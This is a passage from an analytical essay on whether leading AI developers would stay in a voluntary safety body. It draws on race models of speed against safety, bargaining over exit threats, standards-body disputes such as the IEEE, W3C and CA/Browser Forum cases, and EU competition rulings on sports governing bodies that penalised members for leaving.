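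A safety body that enforced a minimum safety level would stop this decline, and a firm that left could again choose its own level. But each team in the model chooses only once, so nobody can respond to a departure. The model helps explain g but contains nothing that corresponds to q.

### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed, which raises existential risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than benefit it.

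In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm could sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone while continuing to race. The article also reports that if one company credibly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

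Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by one company. He modelled three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that best suited the three laboratories would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, its rivals would reduce the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, only 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. This supports the worry behind Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, though it also implies that restraint by one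 company does some good.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from an AI Futures Project scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the speed he assumed.

His model also gives a rough estimate of g. At the pace set by the common rule, a laboratory that arrived a month sooner would raise the expected value of its stake by about 2.75 per cent, mostly by improving its odds of winning the market. The added risk would lower that value by less than 0.1 per cent. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. He also finds that laboratories would have no incentive to break away if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories would publish late or keep some discoveries private.

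The White House Accord sets no limit on pace, so a signatory that abandoned it would gain little time on its rivals. This makes the Accord easier to keep than a rule that slows developers down, but it also limits what the Accord can achieve. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every laboratory spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories raced harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 per cent.

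### Whether rivals would respond

To test whether a laboratory would speed up, Gan holds its rivals' speed constant, which amounts to setting q at zero. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets rivals react. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms are "pacing" if they advance no faster than safety research does.

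Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once either departs. Fudenberg and Koh show that, unless the risk is so high that the threat to race is not credible, this arrangement holds exactly when both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together. In the leaving inequality, q is then close to 1, and the leading developer stays if D is large enough.

They also calculate how the outcome depends on the danger of racing, which they summarise in a single figure, the effective hazard. Let v be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's capability grows. If the effective hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible. If it is above (1 − v)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least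 one firm would do better by changing course. Between the two values, either pacing or racing can last. With v = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, for instance, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. The leading developer in the earlier example stayed because it thought the rule would survive if it stayed. But it might fear that the rule will collapse anyway, with the same loss of 10. It expects to lose 4.4 by leaving, so it would leave if it put the chance of a collapse above 44 per cent. A rumour that another large member is about to resign could raise its estimate above that level.

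Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival notices and keep it even if the rival then races. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model use it only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to punish a departure. A safety body that can respond to cheating therefore has good reason to want its members' progress in the open, but without that ability it may only be showing them how close the race is.

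Both models assume that firms calculate well, which experiments can partly check. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe development, which costs money and moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The company in the lead when the race ends wins the prize, but each unsafe choice it made has raised its risk of a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that being behind pushed human players facing the same kind of choice towards unsafe development.

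This suggests that a leading developer might be most likely to leave when it has large sales but a weaker model than its rivals. The evidence is thin because the players were not running companies, and because the setback in the game hits only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Misjudging the danger

A developer acts on its own estimate of D, which may be badly wrong. In the numerical example, the leading developer stays as long as it believes D is at least about 2.7. It could estimate D at 5, half the true figure of 10, and still stay.

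Estimates of AI risk differ by much more than that. Gan runs his model with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed and again with 25 per cent, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures describe somewhat different events, so they aren't strictly comparable. But suppose that D is proportional to a developer's estimate of the risk, and is 10 when that estimate is 75 per cent. The developer would then narrowly stay at an estimate of 25 per cent and leave at 10 per cent.

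The stability of a body with several leading developers therefore depends on whether the most optimistic one stays. However, part of D is commercial, and companies should be better at judging the cost of a faster race than the chance of a catastrophe.

### Losses that fall on outsiders

Even a developer that estimates the danger correctly has little reason to count the harm to other people. Suppose that D is 10, or $1 billion, because a race would add a 10 per cent chance of destroying a company worth $10 billion. The same disaster would cost everyone else $1 trillion. The small firm expects to gain 2.6, or $260 million, by leaving. There is a 10 per cent chance that its rivals follow and a race begins, so its departure adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster and outsiders can expect to lose $10 billion.

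The newer models also mostly leave out harm to the public, by design. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the social losses. The common rule in Gan's model also serves only the laboratories' interests. A safety body could keep every member and still set rules too lax for the public. Legal liability would help by making developers pay for more of the harm, which raises D.

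*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more radical objection. In its model, firms race however large the AI catastrophe would be, because it would hit winners and losers alike and a firm gains no safety by holding back. Under standard investment theory, a firm should wait when a mistake would be very costly.

The objection is right that D must include only the extra loss that leaving causes. If a developer thinks disaster is equally likely whether it stays or goes, that part of D is zero, however terrible the disaster. With D at zero and the other numbers unchanged, the developer would leave unless it was certain that its rivals would follow. This describes a small firm fairly well but a leading developer less well, because a leading developer's departure changes what the others do and therefore the odds of disaster. Still, a leading developer that has convinced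 itself that nobody can stop the race will behave like a small firm.

### Rivals abroad

An American safety body may have no power over developers in China. This raises c, because every month of testing now gives those developers time to catch up. It also lowers D, because part of the race is happening already. If c rises to 3 and D falls to 5, the threshold rises to about 0.67, and the leading developer leaves.

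Gan leaves foreign rivals out of his model, so his common rule would probably be harder to sustain than the model suggests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the two main players in the race. If that is right, no agreement among American companies can settle it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual conclusion that if we don't build it, they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when the effective hazard is above their upper value, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, Chinese developers might speed up in response to an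 American departure, and D would not fall as far as the argument assumes.

The argument also depends on how close the foreign rivals are. A thirty-day test uses up most of a six-week lead but less than a tenth of a one-year lead.

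## How a threat to leave changes the rules

A leading developer can often gain more by threatening to leave a safety body than by leaving, because the other members may loosen a rule to keep it. How much they concede depends on how each side would fare if the developer left, and on whether the other members believe the threat.

### Exit and voice

The classic account of this choice is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An unhappy member can leave an organisation, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Voice takes effort and may achieve nothing, but the organisation learns what is wrong, which it may not learn from a resignation. Hirschman thought complaints carry more weight when the member could credibly leave. But a member who can leave very easily has little reason to complain.

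In a safety body, the threat to leave gives large firms more influence than small ones. When the developer with 40 per cent of sales objects to the thirty-day rule, the others have to consider what would happen if it left. If a developer with 15 per cent made the same objection, they might tell it that it was free to leave.

Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully exit from a public good or a public harm. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town whose other children attend the state schools. Similarly, a developer that leaves a safety body is still exposed to any disaster the weakened body fails to prevent, which gives it a reason to stay and argue.

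### Bargaining when one firm can walk out

Suppose the members are choosing how strict to make a rule, and t measures its strictness. If the leading firm stays, the rule is worth t to the other members. If the firm leaves, they get 3 from whatever they can keep going among themselves. The leading firm gets 6 − t if it stays, because a stricter rule burdens it more, and w if it leaves. Its outside option, w, depends on the gains and losses in the leaving inequality.

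The firm accepts any rule that leaves it at least as well off as it would be outside, so t can be no higher than 6 − w. If the others propose the rule and the firm can only accept or reject it, they will set t at that limit. When w is 0, the rule can be 6. When w is 2, it falls to 4, a third less strict. When w is 4, the firm would accept nothing above 2. The others do better with the 3 they can get without the firm, so they let it leave.

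The firm leaves only if w is greater than 3. Together the two sides get 6 if it stays and 3 + w if it leaves, so it leaves only when they are jointly better off apart. That is somewhat reassuring for the members, but these totals don't include the effects on the public.

The other members' position matters as much as the leading firm's. If w is 4 and the others would get only 1 without the firm, they would accept a rule of 2 to keep it in. The body would then include every large developer but have a very lax rule.

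The example probably exaggerates the effect of a modest outside option, because the other members can push the firm down to the least it would accept. If the two sides bargained as equals, they might split the 6 evenly and settle on a rule of 3. A firm that gets 3 by staying has no reason to leave for 2, so raising w from 0 to 2 would change nothing. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found support for this in a 1989 bargaining experiment, where an outside option worth less than an even share made little difference.

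### Making the threat credible

A firm can improve its outside option on purpose. Suppose it spends 1 on drafting a rival body's constitution and hiring a few staff, and this raises w from 0 to 2. In the take-it-or-leave-it version, the rule falls from 6 to 4, and the firm gains 1 after paying for its preparations, even if the rival body never opens. Similarly, the Formula One teams announced a breakaway championship before they reached their settlement in 2009.

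Allies strengthen a firm's threat to leave in two ways. Leaving with others raises w, because the firm would not be alone outside the standard, and it would leave the remaining members worse off than if the firm left alone. But competitors who agree to leave together risk legal action for a group boycott, so a firm may prefer allies who are not its competitors, such as large customers.

A friendly government can help a firm more than either. It can press the standards body to change a rule, or assure the firm that it will face no official penalty for ignoring the rule. Meta and Nvidia opposed a proposed government-backed standards body, and the executive order that would have supported it stalled.

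A firm that would lose by leaving may still win concessions, because the other members cannot see w, the amount it would get outside. Suppose the rule is 5 and w is 0. The firm gets 1 inside, so its threat to leave is a bluff. But the others think w might be 2, in which case the firm would leave. If they put the chance of that at p, they can expect 5 − 2p by keeping the rule at 5, or a certain 4 by cutting it to 4. They cut it if p is above one half.

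A body that gives in too easily will face more threats, including from other firms. But refusing to give in is risky, because the body will lose its largest member if the threat is real. The other members could reduce this risk by learning more about w, for instance by asking the firm's customers whether they would accept an uncertified model.

### Choosing a lenient certifier

If several certifiers already compete for a firm's business, it can take its product to a more lenient one instead of founding a rival body. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses what limits this. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval does more to convince users, so the firm looks for the most lenient certifier that users will still believe.

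Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out a simple model. A product is worth *a* + *b* + *c* to its users. Everybody knows *a*, the product's evident appeal, but only the certifier can discover *b*, its hidden quality. The firm chooses *c*, a concession to users that reduces its profit, such as a lower price. Certifiers that give more weight to the firm's profit approve worse products. Users adopt a certified product if its expected value to them is at least zero.

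Suppose that b is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. If a certifier passes every product with hidden quality above some cut-off, the products it passes have an average hidden quality halfway between the cut-off and 10. The most lenient certifier that users will believe then depends on a and c:

| Evident appeal (a) | Concession (c) | Lowest cut-off users will believe | Chance of passing |
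|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −6 | 80% |
| −6 | 0 | 2 | 40% |
| −6 | 2 | −2 | 60% |

The firm with the more appealing product can use a softer certifier and concede nothing. A concession can raise the weaker firm's chance of passing from 40 to 60 per cent, and is worthwhile if it costs less than a third of the firm's profit. In each row, users gain nothing on average from certified products, because the firm has picked a certifier just strict enough to be believed.

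If this carries over to AI, the developers with the best reputations will use the softest auditors. Users' scepticism would still give them some protection, but it would do little for anyone else. A customer who wants a capable coding assistant may not care whether the auditor checked that the model cannot help make a weapon. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) showed in a related model that a standards body is an effective certifier only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. A safety certifier would also have to give weight to the interests of outsiders, who do not choose the certifier.

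Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on 59 standards bodies, nearly all of them in electronics, telecommunications and information technology. As the theory predicts, they found that bodies friendlier to the firms sponsoring a technology demanded weaker concessions from them, such as promises about patent licences. The pattern was clearer in fields with many competing bodies. In fields with few, a friendly body may have to demand large concessions to make weak products acceptable. The evidence is limited because the sample included only bodies that had survived and none of the measured concessions concerned safety.

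Firms sometimes prefer a tough test to a lenient one. In *The optimal choice of pre-launch reviewer*, Gill and Sgroi model a firm that can change its price after a public test, and find that it would choose either the softest test available or the toughest. The toughest is best for the firm when customers start out doubtful and can learn little about the product for themselves. Customers cannot judge for themselves whether an AI model is safe. It is less clear whether they start out doubtful enough to reward a tough audit, though a frightening incident could make them more doubtful.

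### Delay as a bargaining tool

A leading firm can also get its way without threatening to leave. Many standards bodies decide by consensus, which the International Organization for Standardization defines partly as a lack of "sustained opposition" from any major interest on points of substance, so a large firm can hold up a rule by continuing to object.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models such a committee as a war of attrition. Two firms each sponsor a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own proposal but not the other's. They cannot compromise or pay each other to give in, so they wait until one concedes. If a proposal of quality q wins, its sponsor gets Wq and the other firm gets Lq, where W is larger than L. The firms' vested interest, v, is (W − L)/L.

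The firm with the worse proposal concedes first, because it has less to gain by winning and more to gain by adopting the other proposal. The committee therefore picks the better one, but only after a wait of

(v/r) × ln(μ/K)

Here r is the rate at which firms discount the future and μ is the average quality of proposals. K is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as the losing one. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the losing proposal has a quality of 0.5, and r is 10 per cent a year. The wait is 2.9 years if the winner gets twice as much as the loser (v = 1) and 8.6 years if it gets four times as much (v = 3). Real delays can be as long. Farrell and Simcoe cite the International Electrotechnical Commission's annual report for 1991, which gives an average of 87 months (7.25 years) to develop a standard.

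A neutral member with a casting vote can do better, even if it knows nothing about either proposal and picks one at random. It should wait for a while, because weak proposals drop out early, and then choose. With the same figures, the best time to choose is after about 14 months when v is 1 and about 7 months when v is 3, so the choice should come sooner when vested interests are stronger.

In the model, both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard, so delay hurts them both. This assumption is too optimistic for a safety body, because a developer may prefer to have no testing rule. Such a developer benefits from every month the committee spends arguing, and it can hold out indefinitely without a good proposal of its own. That makes the case for a neutral casting vote stronger than it is in the model.

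Large firms may also find it easier to wait. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals. If everybody regards one firm as the natural leader, the others may concede at once. A firm with enough control over the market can also bypass the committee and start using its own standard.

### Patent holders who withheld their promises

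The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes the Wi-Fi standards. It asks companies whose patents a standard needs to send letters of assurance promising to license those patents on reasonable terms. In February 2015 it changed the terms of this promise. Singh (2023), in *The 2022 IEEE IPR Policy Changes*, explains that the new policy favoured basing royalties on the smallest saleable product that used the patent, such as a chip rather than a whole phone. It also largely barred patent holders from seeking injunctions (court orders to stop sales) until the company using the patent had lost in court and on a first appeal.

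In a statement printed in Electronic Design's *Qualcomm responds to updated IEEE standards-related patent policy* (2015), Qualcomm complained that more than fifteen technology companies had objected and "were refused a voice". Qualcomm, Nokia, Ericsson, InterDigital and Huawei all declined to license under the new terms, and they did not have to resign to do so. Sisvel's *IEEE 2015 IPR Policy* explains that a patent owner unwilling to give any of the promises on the IEEE's form could file a negative letter of assurance.

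Singh counted one negative letter between 2011 and 2015, eight in 2016 and ten in 2017. The IEEE received 138 letters in 2015 and 24 in 2017, though some companies may have hurried to submit theirs in early 2015 before the new terms took effect. Negative letters made up 77 per cent of all Wi-Fi letters between January 2016 and June 2019, according to a Justice Department letter that Singh quotes.

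The refusals had less effect on the IEEE's output than these figures suggest. Requests to start new projects in the group of standards that includes Wi-Fi fell from 16.7 a year to 16, which could easily be chance. Supporters of the policy, writing on PYMNTS, said that only a few companies opposed it and that standards work increased. A critic on JD Supra wrote that 75 per cent of the companies submitting letters in 2021 had rejected it. Both could be right, because the companies that submit letters are mostly those with patents to license.

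Seven patent holders also challenged the IEEE's accreditation by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), according to Intellectual Property Watch's *IEEE Patent Policy Changes Seek To Put Brakes On Surging Litigation* (2016). In 2019 ANSI declined to approve two proposed Wi-Fi amendments because of the negative letters.

The US government changed its position on the IEEE's policy twice. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) reviewed the policy for antitrust problems and said it was not the department's role to judge whether the IEEE's choices were right. Under a new administration, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) wrote again that the policy might be discouraging participation and "possibly chilling innovation", and encouraged the IEEE to consider updating it. In April 2021, after another change of administration, the department downgraded the second letter to "advocacy".

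By then the IEEE had announced a review. In September 2022 it conceded both main points. Royalties could now reflect the value of a larger product, and patent holders could seek an injunction against anyone unwilling to negotiate in good faith. The Fair Standards Alliance, which had supported the 2015 policy, accused the IEEE of yielding to "pressure from a minority of stakeholders". The patent holders got most of what they wanted more than seven years after the dispute began, and well after the government had withdrawn its support for them.

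The patent owners had a good outside option because Wi-Fi devices needed their patents whether or not they had promised to license them. They could refuse the rule and still collect royalties. The IEEE did make refusal a little less comfortable. According to another JD Supra article, a company that uses the revised form to refuse must list the known patents concerned. In December 2022, IPWatchdog wrote in *The Top U.S. FRAND / RAND Licensing Developments of 2022* (2022) that it was too early to say how patent owners would respond.

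A safety body faces a similar problem if a member can refuse one rule and keep the benefits of all the others. But the IEEE dispute was mainly about how companies should divide money, so it is a poor guide to how much harm such a retreat would do when the rule protects the public.

### Browser makers and a rival web standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) lost control of its most important standard to a rival body. In the early 2000s it was developing XHTML 2, a tidier successor to HTML, the language of web pages. XHTML 2 would not have worked with existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but lost a straw poll 14 to 8. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG).

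These firms had a small share of the market, since around nine in ten people used Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Microsoft stayed out of the new group. But they wrote a standard that fitted the web as it was, and built it into their browsers. In 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, the W3C's director, admitted that the attempt to move the web to a new format all at once had not worked. The W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as the basis for HTML5 in 2007 and gave up on XHTML 2 two years later.

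For several years the W3C and the WHATWG published competing versions of HTML. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla formed a steering group for the WHATWG in 2017, and in May 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version and endorse the WHATWG's. In the bargaining example's terms, the W3C had almost no fallback, because a web standard that browsers ignore is worth very little. It kept a role in reviewing the standard but not the final say over it.

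The precedent is relevant because three leading AI developers are now planning their own body, SAFA, but it does not show that such a body would be lax. The browser makers left because they thought the W3C's plan was impractical, and they were probably right. Their mistakes were also easier to catch, because people notice quickly when a web page breaks, while a safety standard that is too weak may look satisfactory until something goes wrong.

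### Apple and shorter web certificates

Apple bypassed a standards body to get a stricter rule. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. These companies and the browser makers set common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. A short-lived certificate limits the damage if somebody steals its key, but websites have to renew it more often.

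In September 2019 the Forum voted on a proposal to cut the maximum lifetime from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers and other certificate users that voted supported it. The proposal failed because it needed two-thirds of the certificate authorities' votes, and they opposed it by 20 to 11. In February 2020 Apple announced that its devices would reject certificates issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the Forum added it to its rules that summer.

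Apple did not have to leave the Forum or even threaten to, because few websites would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone. The certificate authorities' votes therefore could not protect the longer lifetime. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists this route, following a leader, as an alternative to negotiating in a committee.

The authorities seem to have learned from the experience. In April 2025 they voted on Apple's proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days in stages by March 2029. Twenty-five voted for it, five abstained and none voted against. Some had probably changed their minds because software now renews certificates automatically, but the authorities also knew that a second refusal might achieve no more than the first.

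Apple imposed a rule that mainly burdened other companies, which is easier than accepting the burden oneself. A cloud provider or a large buyer of AI might be able to do the same by refusing models that have not passed thirty days of outside testing. A developer acting alone can't impose its rule on rivals this way. Websites have to meet the strictest browser's rule because they want their certificates to work in every major browser, but an AI customer may need only one model and can get it from the developer with the laxest rule.

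## When a body may penalise those who leave

A safety body can respond to a firm's threat to leave by threatening to penalise it. In the bargaining example, a firm with an outside option of 2 could hold the rule down to 4. If a penalty for leaving cut that option to 0, the other members could set the rule at 6 again. But such a penalty also keeps in firms that have good reasons to leave, and it protects a bad safety body from competition with a better one.

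European competition authorities have dealt with this problem mainly in sport, where governing bodies have often threatened to ban anyone who takes part in unapproved events. These cases are mostly about money, so they are an imperfect comparison for AI, but they show in some detail what a private body may do to members who go elsewhere.

### Formula One's regulator

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) writes the safety and sporting rules of international motor racing and licenses those who take part. In the 1990s it also had a commercial interest in Formula One, its most valuable championship. Agence Europe (2001) reported that the European Commission formally opened an antitrust investigation in June 1999, claiming that the FIA had abused its powers. The Irish Times' *Ecclestone loosens Formula One grip* describes the concern that the FIA could prevent competition by threatening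 to withdraw licences. For instance, a circuit that hosted a rival series might also lose its Formula One race.

The FIA settled. It leased out the commercial rights to Formula One for 100 years in return for a single payment of about $300 million, so it no longer earned more when the championship did. Bernie Ecclestone, who ran the commercial side, gave up his post as the FIA's vice-president for promotions. The FIA also changed its rules to make it easier for manufacturers and circuits to join other series, according to Autosport's *F1 cleared by EU Competition Commission*. Sportcal's *Commission welcomes progress towards resolving the long-running FIA/Formula One Case* reports that the Commission was satisfied that the FIA would in future be only an "impartial motor sports regulator". The Commission closed the case in October 2001, after a public consultation brought no new complaints.

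The FIA could still refuse an event on safety grounds, but it had given up its main financial reason to misuse that power. The settlement is weaker authority than a judgment because no court tested the Commission's reasoning. It would also be hard to copy, because the FIA could lease its commercial rights to somebody else, but a safety body run by AI developers cannot remove its members' interest in what happens to their rivals.

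### The power to authorise a competitor

The European Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in a case about much smaller races. MOTOE, a Greek non-profit association, wanted to organise motorcycling events. Greek law required the consent of ELPA, a motoring club that represented the International Motorcycling Federation in Greece. ELPA also organised its own motorcycling events and sold sponsorship for them. It never consented, and MOTOE sued the Greek state.

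In *Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v Elliniko Dimosio* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that a state may not give one organiser the power to authorise its competitors unless that power is subject to restrictions, obligations and review. MOTOE, the competitor, did not have to prove that ELPA, the organiser, had acted in bad faith. Weatherill (2009), in *Article 82 EC and sporting 'conflict of interest'*, found the decision striking because the Court refused immunity to a sporting body that mixed regulation with business.

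ELPA's veto came from Greek law, while a private AI body would have to write one into its own rules. For some years such a body could argue that MOTOE did not apply to it, but two judgments of 21 December 2023 ended that argument.

### The skaters

The International Skating Union (ISU) regulates speed skating and figure skating and makes money from its own championships. A South Korean company, Icederby, planned a speed-skating event in Dubai with $2 million in prizes. The ISU's rules allowed it to ban for life any skater who competed in an event it had not authorised. Courthouse News reports that the organisers scrapped the project after the ISU threatened to use that power. Skaters have short careers, and a new event needs well-known skaters, so the ISU could stop the event without banning anyone.

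Two Dutch skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the European Commission in 2014. In December 2017 the Commission found that the International Skating Union's (ISU) rules restricted competition by object. It ordered the ISU to change them but did not impose a fine. Reuters quotes the Commission as calling the penalties "disproportionately punitive".

The ISU had softened its penalties by then. According to an adviser's opinion to the European Court of Justice, the new scale started with a warning for a first infringement. Skaters risked a ban of up to five years for taking part in an unauthorised event through negligence, and up to ten years for doing so deliberately. "Very serious" cases could still bring a lifetime ban.

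In *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), the European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's finding against the rules despite the new scale of penalties. The ISU could approve or reject a rival's event more or less as it liked, and it had no criteria to keep its penalties objective and proportionate.

The Court also objected to how the ISU handled appeals. Skaters could take disputes only to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Switzerland. The Court held that any court reviewing the tribunal's decisions must be able to apply EU competition law and refer questions to the Court of Justice. A safety body that sent every expelled member to private arbitration would face the same objection.

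The skaters won more than nine years after they complained, long after the Dubai event had been abandoned. A legal limit that takes that long to enforce does little to help a firm that needs to leave now.

### The Super League

Twelve leading football clubs from England, Italy and Spain planned a new European competition, the Super League, with 12 to 15 permanent members that would not have to qualify. JP Morgan offered a bridging loan of up to about €4 billion. The clubs still wanted to play in their national leagues, so their agreement made the launch conditional on approval from the governing bodies or on legal protection that would let them stay in those leagues.

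FIFA and UEFA, the world and European governing bodies of football, warned in January 2021 that they would exclude from their competitions any club or player who took part in a breakaway European Super League. On 18 April UEFA and several national associations and leagues threatened to ban the clubs involved from "any other competition at domestic, European or world level", and said their players might be unable to represent their countries. Within two days a commercial court in Madrid ordered FIFA and UEFA not to obstruct the project while the case continued. Most of the clubs withdrew that week anyway, after protests from supporters and pressure from the British government, so it is hard to say how much the threatened bans mattered.

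The Madrid court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance, and it replied in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023). The judges accepted that football needs common rules, because competitions have to fit into one calendar and clubs should qualify on merit. FIFA and UEFA could legitimately require prior approval for new competitions, control who took part, and back those rules with sanctions.

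But FIFA and UEFA also sell their own competitions, so they have a conflict of interest whenever a rival asks for approval. The Court held that the power to approve rivals needs clear limits, especially when a dominant organisation has given itself that power. FIFA and UEFA had no adequate criteria or procedures, so their rules were both an abuse of a dominant position and a restriction by object. The public threats were also unlawful, because making them was a way of applying those rules.

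The Court did not approve the Super League. It stressed in its press release, *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions* (2023), that such a project does not necessarily have to be approved. A body with proper rules might still have rejected it.

An adviser to the European Court of Justice, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, had largely sided with FIFA and UEFA a year earlier. In his view, the clubs were free to set up their own competition outside the existing system, but they could not also expect to keep their places inside it. Any association could reasonably take this position about its members. A developer that quits a safety body has little ground to complain about losing its vote and its certificate.

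The judges disagreed because they thought no competition could survive outside the system, given the control that FIFA and UEFA had over clubs, players and national leagues. Their reasoning therefore applies more strongly to a body as it becomes more powerful. An AI developer can currently sell its models without a certificate from anyone. If insurers and large customers began to require one, a developer outside the body would be in much the same position as a football club outside UEFA.

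### What the criteria demand

The December 2023 judgments require criteria that are transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The Court gave these terms fairly specific meanings, which the examples below apply to a body that certifies AI models.

| What the Court requires | A rule that would probably fail |
|---|---|
| The criteria exist, in an accessible form, before anyone applies them | The board invents a penalty in the week after a member resigns |
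| The criteria are clear and precise | Members must not "act against the interests of safety" |
| Rivals face the same conditions as the body's own side | Founders' models get ten days of testing and everyone else's get thirty |
| Outsiders can meet the conditions in practice | Only laboratories owned by members may carry out the tests |
| The procedure has reasonable time limits | The body can leave an application unanswered for a year |
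| Penalties reflect the nature, length and seriousness of the breach | Any early release brings a permanent ban |
| A court can review the decision effectively | The only appeal goes to a panel that members appoint |

A body can meet all seven requirements and still be strict. For example, a rule that every model must pass thirty days of outside testing could meet them all. The hardest requirement to satisfy is probably that outsiders can meet the conditions in practice, because a rule can apply the same terms to everyone and still favour the firms that wrote it. A test that needs a thousand engineers costs a leading developer far less, relative to its size, than it costs a newcomer.

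According to an essay on EU Law Analysis (2024), the football judgment lets UEFA defend its model of sport but not its monopoly over competitions that follow that model. UEFA could block a closed league, but not a rival open league merely because someone else ran it. If the same reasoning holds for AI, a safety body could require a standard of testing, but it could not penalise a developer for moving to another body that tests just as well.

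### When public interest is a defence

A rule that restricts competition can still fall outside Article 101(1) because it serves the public. The body has to show that it is pursuing a legitimate aim and that the restriction is necessary for that aim and goes no further than it must. The European Court of Justice's *Meca Medina and Majcen v Commission* (2006) is the standard sporting example. Two long-distance swimmers who had tested positive for nandrolone challenged the Olympic anti-doping rules under competition law. They lost because the rules protected athletes' health and fair competition, and the swimmers had not shown that the rules were excessive.

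It has been clear since December 2023 that this defence, which a safety body would naturally raise, is not available for a restriction by object or for conduct that is by its nature an abuse of a dominant position. A court looks first at what the rule does. If the rule lets a body shut out competitors at its own discretion, the body cannot justify it at this stage by pointing to a good purpose, even a sincere one.

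The body can still seek an exemption under Article 101(3), but the four conditions are harder to meet, and the body must prove that it meets each one. In the football case the Court required "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" that outweigh the harm to competition. A dominant firm can seek to justify its conduct in a similar way under Article 102. The judges made clear that FIFA and UEFA would struggle to succeed under either article, because their rules had no criteria and so allowed them to prevent all competition.

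A safety body that has no penalty in its rulebook and improvises one in an emergency may lose the public-interest defence for that reason, even if its fears are correct. This might seem harsh if, for example, a developer resigns on Monday and plans to release a dangerous model on Friday. But the body can foresee such an emergency when it is founded, and it can write the criteria then, when nobody yet knows which member they will hurt.

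Ordinary safety rules have fared better under competition law. After serious accidents in Formula One, the FIA amended its engine safety regulations in 2004, effectively banning rotary valves. A company that had worked with engine makers on the technology complained that those engine makers and others had broken competition law. The European Commission rejected the complaint in August 2011, according to Mondaq's *European Commission rejects antitrust complaint concerning ban on rotary valves*. The rejection does not establish that the rule was lawful, since the Commission can decline to pursue a case for other reasons. Still, the rule governed how everyone built engines and did not punish anyone for racing elsewhere.

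### What courts have done since

The football case returned to Madrid, where the commercial court found in May 2024 that FIFA and UEFA had abused their dominant position and ordered them to stop. It did not order them to authorise the Super League, and it declined to rule in the abstract on future projects. Madrid's provincial court dismissed appeals by UEFA, the Spanish football federation and the Spanish league in October 2025. In February 2026, UEFA and Real Madrid, the last founding club to hold out, announced an agreement in principle meant to end their legal disputes.

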